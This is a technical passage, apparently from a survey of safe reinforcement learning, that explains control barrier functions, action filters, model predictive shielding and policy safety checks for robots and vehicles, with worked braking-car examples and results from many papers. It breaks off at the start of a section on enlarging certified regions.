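With η = 0, h may never decrease. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) calls this too restrictive, because the system could never give up any of its safety margin to do its task. With η = 1, h may fall to zero in a single step. The guarantee is the same for every η if the model is exact, but a smaller η makes the system slow down earlier. If η = 0.1 and h starts at 10, h is still at least about 3.5 after ten steps.

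### The braking car

A car is 10 metres from a wall and approaching it at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The state is irrecoverable even though the distance to the wall is still positive, so distance alone is not a valid control barrier function.

A controller that relied on distance would detect this too late. Suppose it acts ten times a second, with η = 0.1. At constant speed the car covers 1 metre in the next step, which is the 10% of the remaining distance that the condition allows. In the following step the condition allows only 0.9 metres, but the car covers 0.98 metres even with full braking. No action satisfies the condition, and a crash is inevitable with 9 metres to go.

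Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance x gives h = x − v²/8, where v is the speed. At 10 metres and 10 metres per second, h is −2.5, which correctly excludes the state. At 10 metres and 8 metres per second, the stopping distance is 8 metres and h is 2. Full braking keeps h constant, because the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition in every state with h ≥ 0, whatever the value of η, so h is valid.

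The car does not always have to brake fully. At h = 2 and η = 0.1, the function may fall by at most 0.2 in one step. Holding the speed at 8 metres per second would lower it by 0.8, but braking at 3 metres per second squared lowers it by just under 0.2.

The formula depends on the strength of the brakes, so it is only as accurate as the model. A designer who knows only that the brakes can slow the car by at least 3 metres per second squared can use x − v²/6. This function is still valid if the brakes are stronger, but the car then slows down earlier than necessary.

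### Correcting actions with a quadratic program

Guerrier and colleagues describe the usual way to use a control barrier function. The policy proposes an action, and a filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. If the condition is linear in the action, finding the closest action means minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. This is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one at every control step.

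Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combine such a filter with a learned model in an algorithm called RL-CBF. The system follows

s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)a_t + d(s_t)

The designer supplies f and g, which may be inaccurate. A Gaussian process learns the remainder d, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The barrier has the linear form h(s) = pᵀs + q. When the policy proposes the action a₀, the filter finds the smallest correction a for which

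pᵀ(f + g(a₀ + a) + μ) − k|p|ᵀσ + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε

The term with k subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and k = 2 corresponds to a 95% range. That percentage describes a single prediction, but the theorem applies it to the system's whole future.

The variable ε is a slack that lets the filter return an action when none satisfies the condition. It is given a very large weight, such as 10¹², so that the filter uses it only as a last resort. Slack can accumulate over several steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the slack at every step is at most ε, the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1, a slack of 0.05 per step can let h fall to −0.5.

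A filter does not by itself improve the policy. If the policy keeps proposing actions that would hit an obstacle, the filter keeps steering around it, and the algorithm may go on improving proposals that are never carried out. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to predict the sum of the earlier corrections and add its output to the proposal. The policy then improves around the actions the system took, and the filter has less to correct over time.

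The first test of RL-CBF used a simulated pendulum and a model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. During training, the pendulum stayed within the permitted one radian (57 degrees) either side of upright. At that limit, its motor could accelerate it more than three times as hard as gravity, so recovery was fairly easy. In a second test, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay 2 metres from its neighbours. There were no violations with the filter, while almost every trial without it had collisions. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy for this task, but the filter still kept it safe.

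Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that linear barriers can describe only obstacles with flat sides. They write the condition in continuous time, where the rate of change of h is linear in the action even if h is curved. A round obstacle can then have the barrier ‖p − p_o‖² − r², where p is the robot's position, p_o the obstacle's centre and r the minimum distance. A Gaussian process gives a range for the unknown part of the dynamics, and the condition must hold for the worst case in that range. The guarantee also requires the filter to run often enough, since the system keeps moving between corrections.

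They also compute gradients through the quadratic program, so the learning algorithm can account for how the filter will change each proposal. This helped little when a robot drove around circular obstacles, where the corrections changed smoothly. It helped much more in the car-following task, where the filter could brake or accelerate abruptly. They report no safety violations in either test.

But a filter can make the policy worse in new surroundings. Emam and colleagues trained an agent with a filter that always diverted it near obstacles, so it learned that those places had low value. When they moved the obstacles, the agent reached the goal in only 17% of 200 new layouts, compared with 81% for an agent trained without obstacles. Changing the value estimates to ignore the filter's future corrections, while leaving the filter in place, raised the success rate to 63%.

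### Constraints that actions affect only later

Braking changes a car's speed at once but its position only afterwards, so the current action may have no immediate effect on a barrier that depends only on position. Control engineers describe this delay by the relative degree, which is the number of time steps (or, in continuous time, derivatives) before the action affects the constraint.

In their car-following test, Emam and colleagues used a cascaded barrier, which combines h with its rate of change and requires ḣ + γh ≥ 0. For the car and the wall, h is the distance x and ḣ is −v, so the condition is v ≤ γx, a speed limit proportional to the distance. To stay within it, the car must be able to brake at γv. At 10 metres per second with γ = 1, that is 10 metres per second squared, far more than the brakes can provide. With γ = 0.4 the brakes are just strong enough, but the car can then drive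 at 10 metres per second only if it is at least 25 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, instead compare states m steps apart, where m is the relative degree. With the sign convention used here, their condition is

h(s_{t+m}) ≥ (1 − η)^m h(s_t)

For m = 3 and η = 0.3, the function may lose up to 66% of its value over three steps. The induction now advances m steps at a time, so the first m states must already be safe. The condition also does not solve the stopping-distance problem, because m counts the steps until an action has any effect, not the steps until the car can stop.

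The policy was trained to drive through a simulated six-lane junction with up to eight other vehicles. The state had 41 variables, and the designers supplied the vehicle model. Violations below are average shortfalls in squared distance, so they measure severity as well as frequency.

| Method | Violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised barrier, adaptive η | 0.169 | −1.05 |
| Generalised barrier, fixed η | 0.374 | −0.77 |
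| Constraint on each of 10 predicted steps | 0.493 | −0.79 |
| Model-free constrained policy optimisation | 0.646 | −0.74 |

The paper's headline result is that the adaptive version has up to 74% fewer violations than the model-free method. Compared with the other model-based method, it has 66% fewer violations but a lower return. The adaptive rule loosens the condition by raising η when predicted violations are too high. This can help because an overly strict condition often leaves no acceptable policy update, and the algorithm then falls back on a cruder recovery step.

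Ma, Chen and colleagues also tested a trained policy on a real car at a two-lane junction, with virtual traffic for safety. In nine scenarios, the car avoided the virtual vehicles by slowing, stopping, accelerating or steering around them. Violations still occurred in simulation, which they attribute to the algorithm solving the constrained problem only approximately.

### Learning the barrier with the policy

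So far the designer has had to supply the function h. CRABS, Luo and Ma's algorithm from *Learning Barrier Certificates*, learns a certificate, a model and a policy together. It requires a list of forbidden states and a safe starting policy, though that policy may earn almost no reward.

The certificate must be non-negative at the starting state s₀ and negative on every forbidden state. CRABS builds both properties into its form:

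h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s)

Here f is a neural network, softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), and B is a hand-designed function that is near zero on typical safe states and above 1 on forbidden ones. At the starting state, h is about 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31, whatever the network has learned. On forbidden states, h is negative because B is above 1.

The remaining property is that no state with h ≥ 0 leads to one with h < 0. CRABS checks every next state predicted by an ensemble of five networks, which it treats as a calibrated model. It then repeats four steps:

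1. It collects data on the real system. In each state it samples 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and runs one that keeps all the predicted next states inside the region h ≥ 0. If there is none, it uses the certified policy's own action.
2. It fits the ensemble to all the data.
3. It searches for states inside the region from which the policy would leave it, using 10,000 candidate states, and trains the certificate to remove these failures. An extra term discourages the region from shrinking.
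4. It improves the policy's reward, and uses the same search to keep the policy certified.

As the model becomes more accurate, its predictions spread less, so CRABS can certify more states. The policy can then explore a larger region.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with two to four state variables. In Upright, a pendulum must stay above the horizontal, and the reward is highest when it is vertical. In Tilt, the reward is highest when the pendulum leans 24 degrees, the furthest the motor can hold it. In Move, a cart must carry a pole away from the centre without letting it lean more than 11 degrees. In Swing, the cart must swing the pole as far as possible without letting it fall. The last three tasks reward the agent for approaching the limits.

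CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. The four algorithms it was compared with needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum. One of them was soft actor-critic with a fixed penalty of 30 for a violation. Raising the penalty to 100 still left about 167 violations and reduced the return to below 2. This result is poor evidence against penalties in general, because soft actor-critic had no model to predict violations. It also had a higher return than CRABS on Move and Swing.

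After four runs without a violation, the chance that a run contains one could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The count also excludes any violations from before the safe starting policy existed. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by training soft actor-critic for up to 100,000 steps and choosing the first policy that passed a safety test. They say they offer no formal guarantee for the whole algorithm, because the search for failures can miss some.

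They also tried CRABS with a handcrafted barrier that stayed fixed during training. It received little reward and had many violations. They attribute this to the safeguard sometimes finding no action that stayed inside the region, as happened with the car that used distance as its barrier.

### Barriers in predictive control

A filter checks one step ahead, so it may let the policy drive straight at an obstacle and correct its course only at the last moment. Model predictive control replans after every action, as the planner of Liu and colleagues does. Several recent methods use it and impose the barrier condition on every step of the plan.

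*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune such a planner, including the fraction η of its value that the barrier may lose per step. In one version, a neural network chooses η from the current state. For a simulated vehicle that had to pass a fixed obstacle while planning only one step ahead, training reduced the total cost from 21,892 to 6,627. The network learned to let the barrier fall only slowly near the obstacle and faster on open ground.

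The planner uses the exact dynamics, but it is not always safe. In a second task with two moving obstacles, it collided before training and avoided the obstacles afterwards. The barrier was the squared distance to each obstacle minus the obstacle's squared radius. This leaves out the stopping distance, although the vehicle's acceleration is limited, so in some states no action satisfies the barrier condition and the planner needs slack variables. A slack variable with a large weight is a linear penalty, so training in effect teaches the planner to avoid the states where it applies.

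Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the dynamics and the barrier together. Their algorithm, PECTS, is not given the forbidden states in advance. A simulated laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and a network learns the barrier function h from these labels.

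Because the dynamics are noisy, the condition applies to the expected next value of h, which must be at least 95% of the current value. Computing that expectation exactly would be slow, so PECTS uses a lower bound. It represents h with a network whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, which guarantees that the expectation is at least h(mean) − L√(total predicted variance). The planner simulates many action sequences and replaces the start of any that break the condition with the start of one that does not. If it finds no acceptable plan in five attempts, it ignores reward and maximises the safety margin.

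PECTS was trained on two tasks with each of three simulated vehicles, then tested for 1,000 episodes per combination, with no violations. A similar planner that used a learned safety classifier and a penalty of 1,000 in place of the barrier also had no violations in five of the six combinations, and on two of these it earned 4% and 7% more reward than PECTS. In the sixth, which used a car with limited steering, it violated the constraint in 10.5% of episodes. It reached its goal in 77% of episodes there, compared with 98% for PECTS. The barrier thus had a clear safety advantage only where manoeuvring was hardest. These results do not include violations during training.

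With unbounded noise, no barrier can guarantee safety forever, so Kaypak and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe region within K steps. An earlier bound stayed close to 1 throughout their example, which makes it useless. Their new bound was close to zero for K = 25 but rose near obstacles for K = 40 and K = 50. The condition guarantees less as the horizon grows, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08, and an episode of this task lasts 1,000 steps.

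### Barriers compared with penalties

A penalty only needs to know when a violation has occurred. Barrier methods generally need more, as the table shows.

| Method | What the designer supplies | State variables | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Rough model, valid linear barrier | 2 to 10 | None in training |
| Emam and colleagues | Partial model, valid barrier | 3 to 10 | None reported |
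| Ma, Chen and colleagues | Vehicle model, distance functions | 41 | Some |
| *Learning Barrier Certificates* | Forbidden states, safe starting policy | 2 to 4 | None in 16 runs |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues | Exact model, distance functions | 4 | Collisions before training |
| Kaypak and colleagues | Sensor that labels nearby states | 3 to 4, plus the goal's position | None in tests |

Learning the barrier still requires prior knowledge. CRABS needs a safe starting policy instead of a valid barrier. PECTS needs neither, but for the vehicle that controls its acceleration, the vehicle's sensor enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the approach speed. This is the stopping-distance formula again, which the designer has to know to include.

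A valid barrier with no slack has an advantage over a penalty because no reward can outweigh it, but it also excludes some safe states. For example, a car with the cascaded barrier must keep 25 metres away at a speed from which it could stop in 12.5 metres. Guerrier and colleagues note that designers usually do not know the largest region they could certify, so they cannot tell how much performance they are giving up. A well-tuned penalty can use more of the safe region, but tuning it may involve violating the constraints.

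The number of state variables matters mainly for finding and checking a barrier. Evaluating a known barrier in the current state takes little computation, and the quadratic program grows with the number of actions and constraints. Checking the condition everywhere is much harder, since a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. CRABS replaces the grid with a search, but each run of Swing still took about 60 hours, more than half of it on the barrier. Luo and Ma see the model as the bigger obstacle. In higher dimensions, they found it difficult to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated enough, even on the kinds of states it had trained on.

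## Safety checks on policies and actions before they run

A safety check uses the learned model to predict what a policy or an action would do, and lets it run only if the predicted outcome is safe enough. As with a valid barrier function, no reward can outweigh the check. Valid barrier functions are hard to find, and the check doesn't need one.

A penalty alone cannot enforce a state constraint, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. A safety check ignores reward and tests only whether the model predicts a violation, so it enforces the constraint to the extent that the model's predictions are correct.

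### Checking a whole policy

Polymenakos and colleagues added such a check to SafePen. If Q, the predicted probability of a safe trajectory, is below the threshold, the algorithm blocks the policy, raises the weight ξ on Q and optimises again. With a threshold of 90%, the check might wrongly pass a policy whose true chance of staying safe is 80%, or wrongly block one whose true chance is 98%. The first error can damage the robot, while the second initially only adds computation. A cautious designer would therefore set the threshold above the probability of safety she requires.

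However, learning can stop if the check wrongly blocks too many policies, because a blocked policy collects no data. Suppose the model predicts that the car will stop 2 metres before the limit, with a standard deviation of 2 metres because it has little data at that speed. The predicted risk is 16%, so the check blocks the policy. If the true standard deviation is half a metre, the risk is only 0.003%, but the agent needs real data to learn this. A higher ξ may lead the optimiser to aim for 3 metres before the limit instead. That policy has a predicted risk of 7%, so it passes and provides data from a similar speed. If no policy passes, the designer has to collect data another way, such as with a controller she already trusts, or accept more risk for one run.

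Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass the check by mistake. If each of 20 unsafe policies had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. SafePen's attempts are not independent, because they all use the same model. As ξ rises, the optimiser increasingly maximises Q, the same number that the check tests, so a model error that makes unsafe policies look safe will affect both the optimisation and the check. Checking with a second model, fitted to separate data, could catch some of these policies.

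Polymenakos and colleagues counted blocked episodes and violations when they tested SafePILCO, the software version of the algorithm. The counts below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Task | Tolerated risk | Maximum episodes | Blocked episodes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a junction | 5% | 8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Temperature in two rooms | 5% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimming robot | 20% | 12 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

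In the heating task, the check never blocked a policy, so the safety term in the objective was enough to produce policies that passed. If every run used all 12 of its episodes, and blocked episodes count towards the 12, the swimming robot violated its joint limits in about 4% of real episodes, far below the tolerated 20%. On the same assumptions, the junction runs contained 66 real episodes. None had a collision, so if the episodes were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is 4.4%, just under the tolerated 5%. The heating task had at most 40 episodes, which is too few to show that the risk was below 5%. The counts also don't measure how many of the blocked policies were dangerous, because those policies never ran.

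The check depends on how well moment matching estimates Q. Polymenakos and colleagues proposed replacing that estimate with the guaranteed bound on the model's trajectories, which should pass fewer unsafe policies but block more safe ones. The bound was already very wide after five actions in the mountain-car test, and a policy at the junction runs for 25 steps. The bound would also not stop a policy that exploits errors in the model.

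### Checking each action

Checking a policy requires predicting a whole episode from its start, whereas checking an action only requires predicting far enough from the latest measured state to show that the system can still reach safety. Barrier-based filters show this with a function of the state, while shielding methods simulate a backup policy taking over.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) combines a learned policy with a backup policy that can keep the system safe forever once it has reached certain states. For a car, these could be the states in which it is standing still. At each step, the shield does the following:

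1. It predicts the next state under the learned policy's action.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation stays safe and reaches one of the states that the backup can hold, the learned policy's action runs.
4. Otherwise, the backup's action runs.

The car approaching a wall at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop. It makes ten decisions a second, and the learned policy always proposes holding speed. At 14 metres from the wall, this would take the car to 13 metres, from which it can still stop, so the shield allows the action. At 13 metres, it would take the car to 12 metres, which is too close to stop in time, so the backup policy brakes instead and the car can stop half a metre from the wall.

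The shield runs an action from the learned policy only if the backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. When an action fails this test, the backup takes over from the current state, which the shield has already established it can handle. If the model is exact, this keeps the system safe indefinitely.

N affects performance but not safety. The car needs 25 steps to stop from 10 metres per second, so with N = 20 the simulated car is still moving at 2 metres per second when the simulation ends. The shield therefore rejects the action, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

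An error in the model can make the shield fail. Suppose the model assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, when the true figure is 4. The shield then calculates a stopping distance of 10 metres and lets the car hold its speed until it is 10 metres from the wall. Even with its brakes fully on, the car hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second. Measuring the state at every step does not prevent the crash, because the measurements reveal the error only once the car is braking, when it is too late to stop.

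*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to noisy systems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee, and that the original method needs known, deterministic dynamics. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, as PILCO does. Their shield allows an action only if the backup would then bring the system back safely with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If the tolerances ε_t add up to ε over the episode, the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

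Splitting a 10% risk equally over 1,000 steps allows a 0.01% risk per step. To confirm such a small risk by sampling, the shield would need to simulate, for every decision, about 30,000 trajectories without a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this sampling by computing the probabilities from the Gaussian process's formulas.

Such small tolerances make the check very sensitive to the predicted spread. If the risk comes from a single upper limit, a tolerance of 0.01% keeps the predicted mean 3.7 standard deviations below it. If the true spread is 1.5 times the prediction, the actual risk is 0.66%, or 66 times the tolerance. With a 10% tolerance, the same error would only double the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations on several continuous control tasks. The method requires a linear backup policy and a region that this policy is known never to leave, and every episode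 must start in that region.

### Approximate model-based shielding

For many systems, nobody can supply a trusted backup policy. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) learn a backup policy that minimises violations, along with a task policy that maximises reward and a neural-network model. At each step, the shield simulates many rollouts of the task policy and counts how many stay safe for the next n steps. If too few do, the backup policy acts.

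This shield tests whether the task policy would stay safe if it carried on, whereas model predictive shielding tests whether the backup could still rescue the system. This shield can therefore intervene too late. For the car near the wall, a look-ahead of one second predicts a collision only when the car is within 10 metres of the wall, but the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. The look-ahead has to be longer than 1.25 seconds plus the time between decisions. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can extend the look-ahead with a network that estimates the cost beyond the last simulated step.

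Their guarantee concerns the estimated probability of staying safe for n steps. This estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the shield samples at least

m = (2/ε²) log(2/δ)

rollouts and the model is accurate enough. In their theorem, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. This divides the permitted error in half. Sampling may contribute ε/2, and the model may contribute ε/(2n) at each of n steps.

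With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the shield needs about 4,240 rollouts for each decision. The condition on the model is much harder to meet. If the real and predicted distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, their means may differ by at most ε/n standard deviations, which is 0.0017 for a look-ahead of 30 steps. More rollouts cannot make up for a worse model. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption about the model quite strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

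The shield alone gave very uneven returns in simulated navigation tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy and the backup repeatedly counteracted each other. The task policy steers towards a goal behind a hazard, the backup brakes, and the task policy then steers towards the hazard again. The robot stays safe but never learns to drive around the hazard.

They therefore subtract a weighted cost from the task policy's reward during training, so that it learns to propose safer actions. Two further versions also reduce the credit for reward earned through unsafe behaviour. In the easiest task, the version with the simple penalty had about 9,400 violations in a million frames. The same kind of model with an augmented Lagrangian and no shield had about 25,000. The shielded version earned 10% less reward in that task, and about 33% and 21% less in the other two. In a run ten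 times as long, the simple-penalty version's performance got worse, while the two further versions were more stable.

### How far to trust a learned backup

A learned backup is less of a problem if the shield tests it in simulation before relying on it. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) start with hand-designed backup policies, each of which can hold the system in a small safe region, and train a neural network as an additional backup. The shield counts a state as safe if at least one backup can bring the system from there to one of these regions without a violation. A poor network therefore adds few safe states, but it does not make the shield accept unsafe ones. As the network improves, the agent can explore further. In a test on a pendulum, the set of states counted as safe grew without any violations during training. The method requires known dynamics,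 because a backup that passes a simulation with the wrong dynamics could fail on the real system.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, also drop the assumption of known dynamics. They train the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the constraint, without discounting late violations. The shield allows an action if the risk of a violation is low enough when the backup policy takes over afterwards. They contrast this with Recovery RL, an earlier method that estimates the risk under the task and backup policies combined. With that estimate, an unsafe task policy makes even recoverable states look dangerous, which leads to unnecessary interventions.

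In small environments with finitely many states, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost every case, but its formal guarantee for a learned model requires far more data than most agents could collect. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the look-ahead and ε′ is at most the tolerated risk per step. For 64 states, H = 20 and ε′ = 1%, this product is 256 million, before multiplying by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

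An equal split of the risk is usually too cautious, because most steps use little of their allowance. RECREG can instead keep a running budget and, at each step, subtract only the risk of an immediate violation. For episodes that never end, the allowances have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. One proposed formula is ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). If ε is 10%, the allowance at the thousandth step is only 0.000006%, so in a noisy system the backup may be in control almost all the time.

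*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for model error in the shield in another way. The method learns a range for each transition probability, builds a shield that allows for these ranges, and then trains the policy with the shield active. The agent collects its first samples before the shield exists, so the shield cannot prevent violations during that stage.

### A hard override against a penalty

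Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared an override with an adaptive penalty that uses the same safety test. Their agent balances a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart or a planar quadrotor, and chooses how long to hold each action before the next update. Longer intervals reduce computation and communication but leave the agent less able to react.

A linear model predicts a critical variable, such as the tilt, at the next update. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a precomputed controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. Instead of this override, the comparison version subtracts a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, whenever the prediction exceeds the threshold.

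The override had no hard violations by construction. At the best checkpoint from training, the penalty version's highest hard-violation rate was 35.4%, on the planar quadrotor. By the end of training, its rate was 59% on the quadrotor and 43% on the pendulum, where the standard deviation between runs was 49 percentage points. The override did not reduce performance, since the penalty version's average intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than the override's.

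This is strong evidence that a penalty can fail to enforce a limit that an override enforces, but two details weaken the comparison. The controller replaces every action that fails the test, so the zero follows from the design and does not show that the test catches every danger. The agent with the override also received a fixed penalty of 100 each time the override acted, so the experiment compares an override plus a fixed penalty with an adaptive penalty alone.

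The result also depended on the task and the learning algorithm. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, Haroon and colleagues trained both versions with soft actor-critic instead of the algorithm used in the main comparison. Neither version had any violations, and the penalty version had slightly longer intervals. The override never had to act in normal conditions, and it would have had no guarantee if it had, because the precomputed controller was unstable even at the shortest interval.

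To use the override, the designer must supply a state around which to balance, a linear model that is accurate near that state, and a controller that can recover from the threshold without exceeding the motors' limits. The proof shows that a combined measure of distance from the balanced state does not grow under this controller in the linear model, although an individual variable such as the tilt can still grow for a while.

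The system tolerated some error in the model. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the cart-pole task by 30% without updating the controller, the override acted in 14% of steps and the system remained stable.

### How a filter affects learning

An action filter changes what the agent experiences. Suppose the agent proposes full throttle near the wall and the filter brakes instead. There are several ways to record this for training:

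- The algorithm can record full throttle together with the result of braking, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions, such as PPO, need this form. But full throttle now looks as good as braking, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it.
- Algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions can record braking with its result. The agent then learns how good braking is, but gets no new information about full throttle and may continue to overrate it.
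- RECREG learns from the action that ran and also assigns the rejected action a value of zero. This works if rewards are never negative. If every step costs 1, zero is better than any action the agent can take, and it would learn to prefer rejected actions. The convergence proof therefore assumes non-negative rewards.

Another solution is to penalise the policy when a safety filter corrects its actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight through a space slightly too small for it. At each step, their filter searches for the smallest change to the action that still allows a safe plan. They subtract α times the squared size of this change from the reward. The highest possible return is 250.

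| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |

With α = 1, the policy's return fell by 85% without the filter. With α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, although results without it varied widely. All the policies still violated constraints when they flew without the filter, so a designer cannot remove it after training.

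The filter helped most during training, when violations fell from at least 67% of steps to about 0.2%. Some remained because the filter used slack so that it always had a solution. In the final test with the filter on, the best policy trained this way earned only 2% more than the best one trained with a violation penalty. The filter also made each training step about five times slower, though the agent needed fewer steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter likewise sped up learning for a drifting car. It made large corrections early in training, but tracking errors still cut some episodes short. It made fewer corrections as the policy improved.

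In theory, a filter need not reduce the final reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The policy can still take every safe action, and the filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The best policy with the filter therefore earns as much as the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on after training.

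A filter that relies on a learned model will not be perfect, because it blocks safe actions where the model is uncertain, and the best policy may need some of those actions. The proof also assumes that the filter never changes, but this one changes whenever the algorithm updates the model.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car-like robot. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated a learned fallback policy until the robot came to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs of each of two tasks, and in one task the agent earned more reward than it did without a filter. These results support simulating the fallback policy over relying on a network's estimate of safety, provided the simulation is accurate.

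### When to check policies, actions or both

A policy check is the better choice when nothing can safely take over during a run. For example, a hopping robot cannot stop in mid-air. Limits on a total, such as wear over an episode, also require a policy check, because actions that are acceptable individually may together exceed the limit. The check works best for short episodes, where the prediction is still precise at the end.

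An action check suits long episodes and systems that can reach a safe state quickly. A delivery robot that can stop within two seconds needs only about two seconds of accurate prediction, even if it drives for an hour. But its computer has to finish the simulation between decisions, and the backup has to work from the first episode, when the learned model is least accurate.

If both checks are possible, the policy check should simulate the policy together with its action filter, because that combination will run on the real system. The simulation also shows how often the backup would take over. If it takes over in half the steps, the policy is unlikely to do its task well, and further training in the model would be more useful than a real run. Two checks that use the same model can miss the same hazard, so the action check protects more if it uses a separate model or a direct measurement,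 such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

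## What the safety guarantees assume

Two methods can both have a 95% safety guarantee and still protect a robot very differently. To compare them, we need to know what each guarantee bounds, what its probability refers to, whether it covers the model or the real system, and what it assumes.

### How to read a guarantee

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish safety at each step from safety over the system's whole operation. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

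The probability can also refer to different sources of chance. Koller and colleagues treat deterministic systems, so chance enters only through the noisy measurements that the model learns from. The system never violates the constraint if the model's stated ranges contain the true dynamics, and δ is the probability that those ranges don't. The risk therefore doesn't add up over runs. With δ = 10%, the chance of no violation is at least 90% for one run, for 15 runs or forever.

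Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, all the policies the algorithm runs have an expected cost within the budget. For δ = 5%, that probability is at least 90%. Even when they all do, individual episodes can exceed the budget, because it limits only the expected cost. With a budget of 0.1 violating steps per episode, the expected total over 100 episodes can be up to ten violating steps.

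Some theorems apply only to the model. For example, the trajectory bound of Polymenakos and colleagues assumes that the real dynamics are a sample from the fitted Gaussian process.

### The confidence bound for Gaussian processes

The most developed theory for learned models instead assumes that the true dynamics f are a fixed, unknown function, and that f minus a prior guess has a norm of at most B. The kernel of the Gaussian process defines this norm, which is larger for functions that take larger values or change faster.

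Suppose the kernel has a maximum of 1 and falls to 0.61 over one length scale. A function that rises from 0 to 1 over one length scale then has a norm of at least 1.26. If it makes the same rise over a tenth of a length scale, its norm is at least 10. A function that jumps has no finite norm, which rules out, for example, the sudden change in a robot's velocity when its foot hits the ground.

Under this assumption and with Gaussian noise, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state and action z, every state variable j and every episode n:

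|μ_{n,j}(z) − f_j(z)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(z)

Here μ and σ are the model's predicted mean and standard deviation. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, the multiplier is

β_n = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

where m is the number of state variables. The term γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the data collected so far could have reduced the model's uncertainty. For common smooth kernels it grows slowly with the amount of data, so the ranges can still shrink as σ falls.

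With B = 2, γ = 20, m = 4 and δ = 5%, β is about 9.1. If the predicted standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the range extends 46 centimetres either side of the mean, compared with 10 centimetres for the usual two standard deviations. The range is wider because it has to contain the true value for all inputs and after all episodes at once, even though the agent chose its data using earlier versions of the model.

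### Enlarging a certified region

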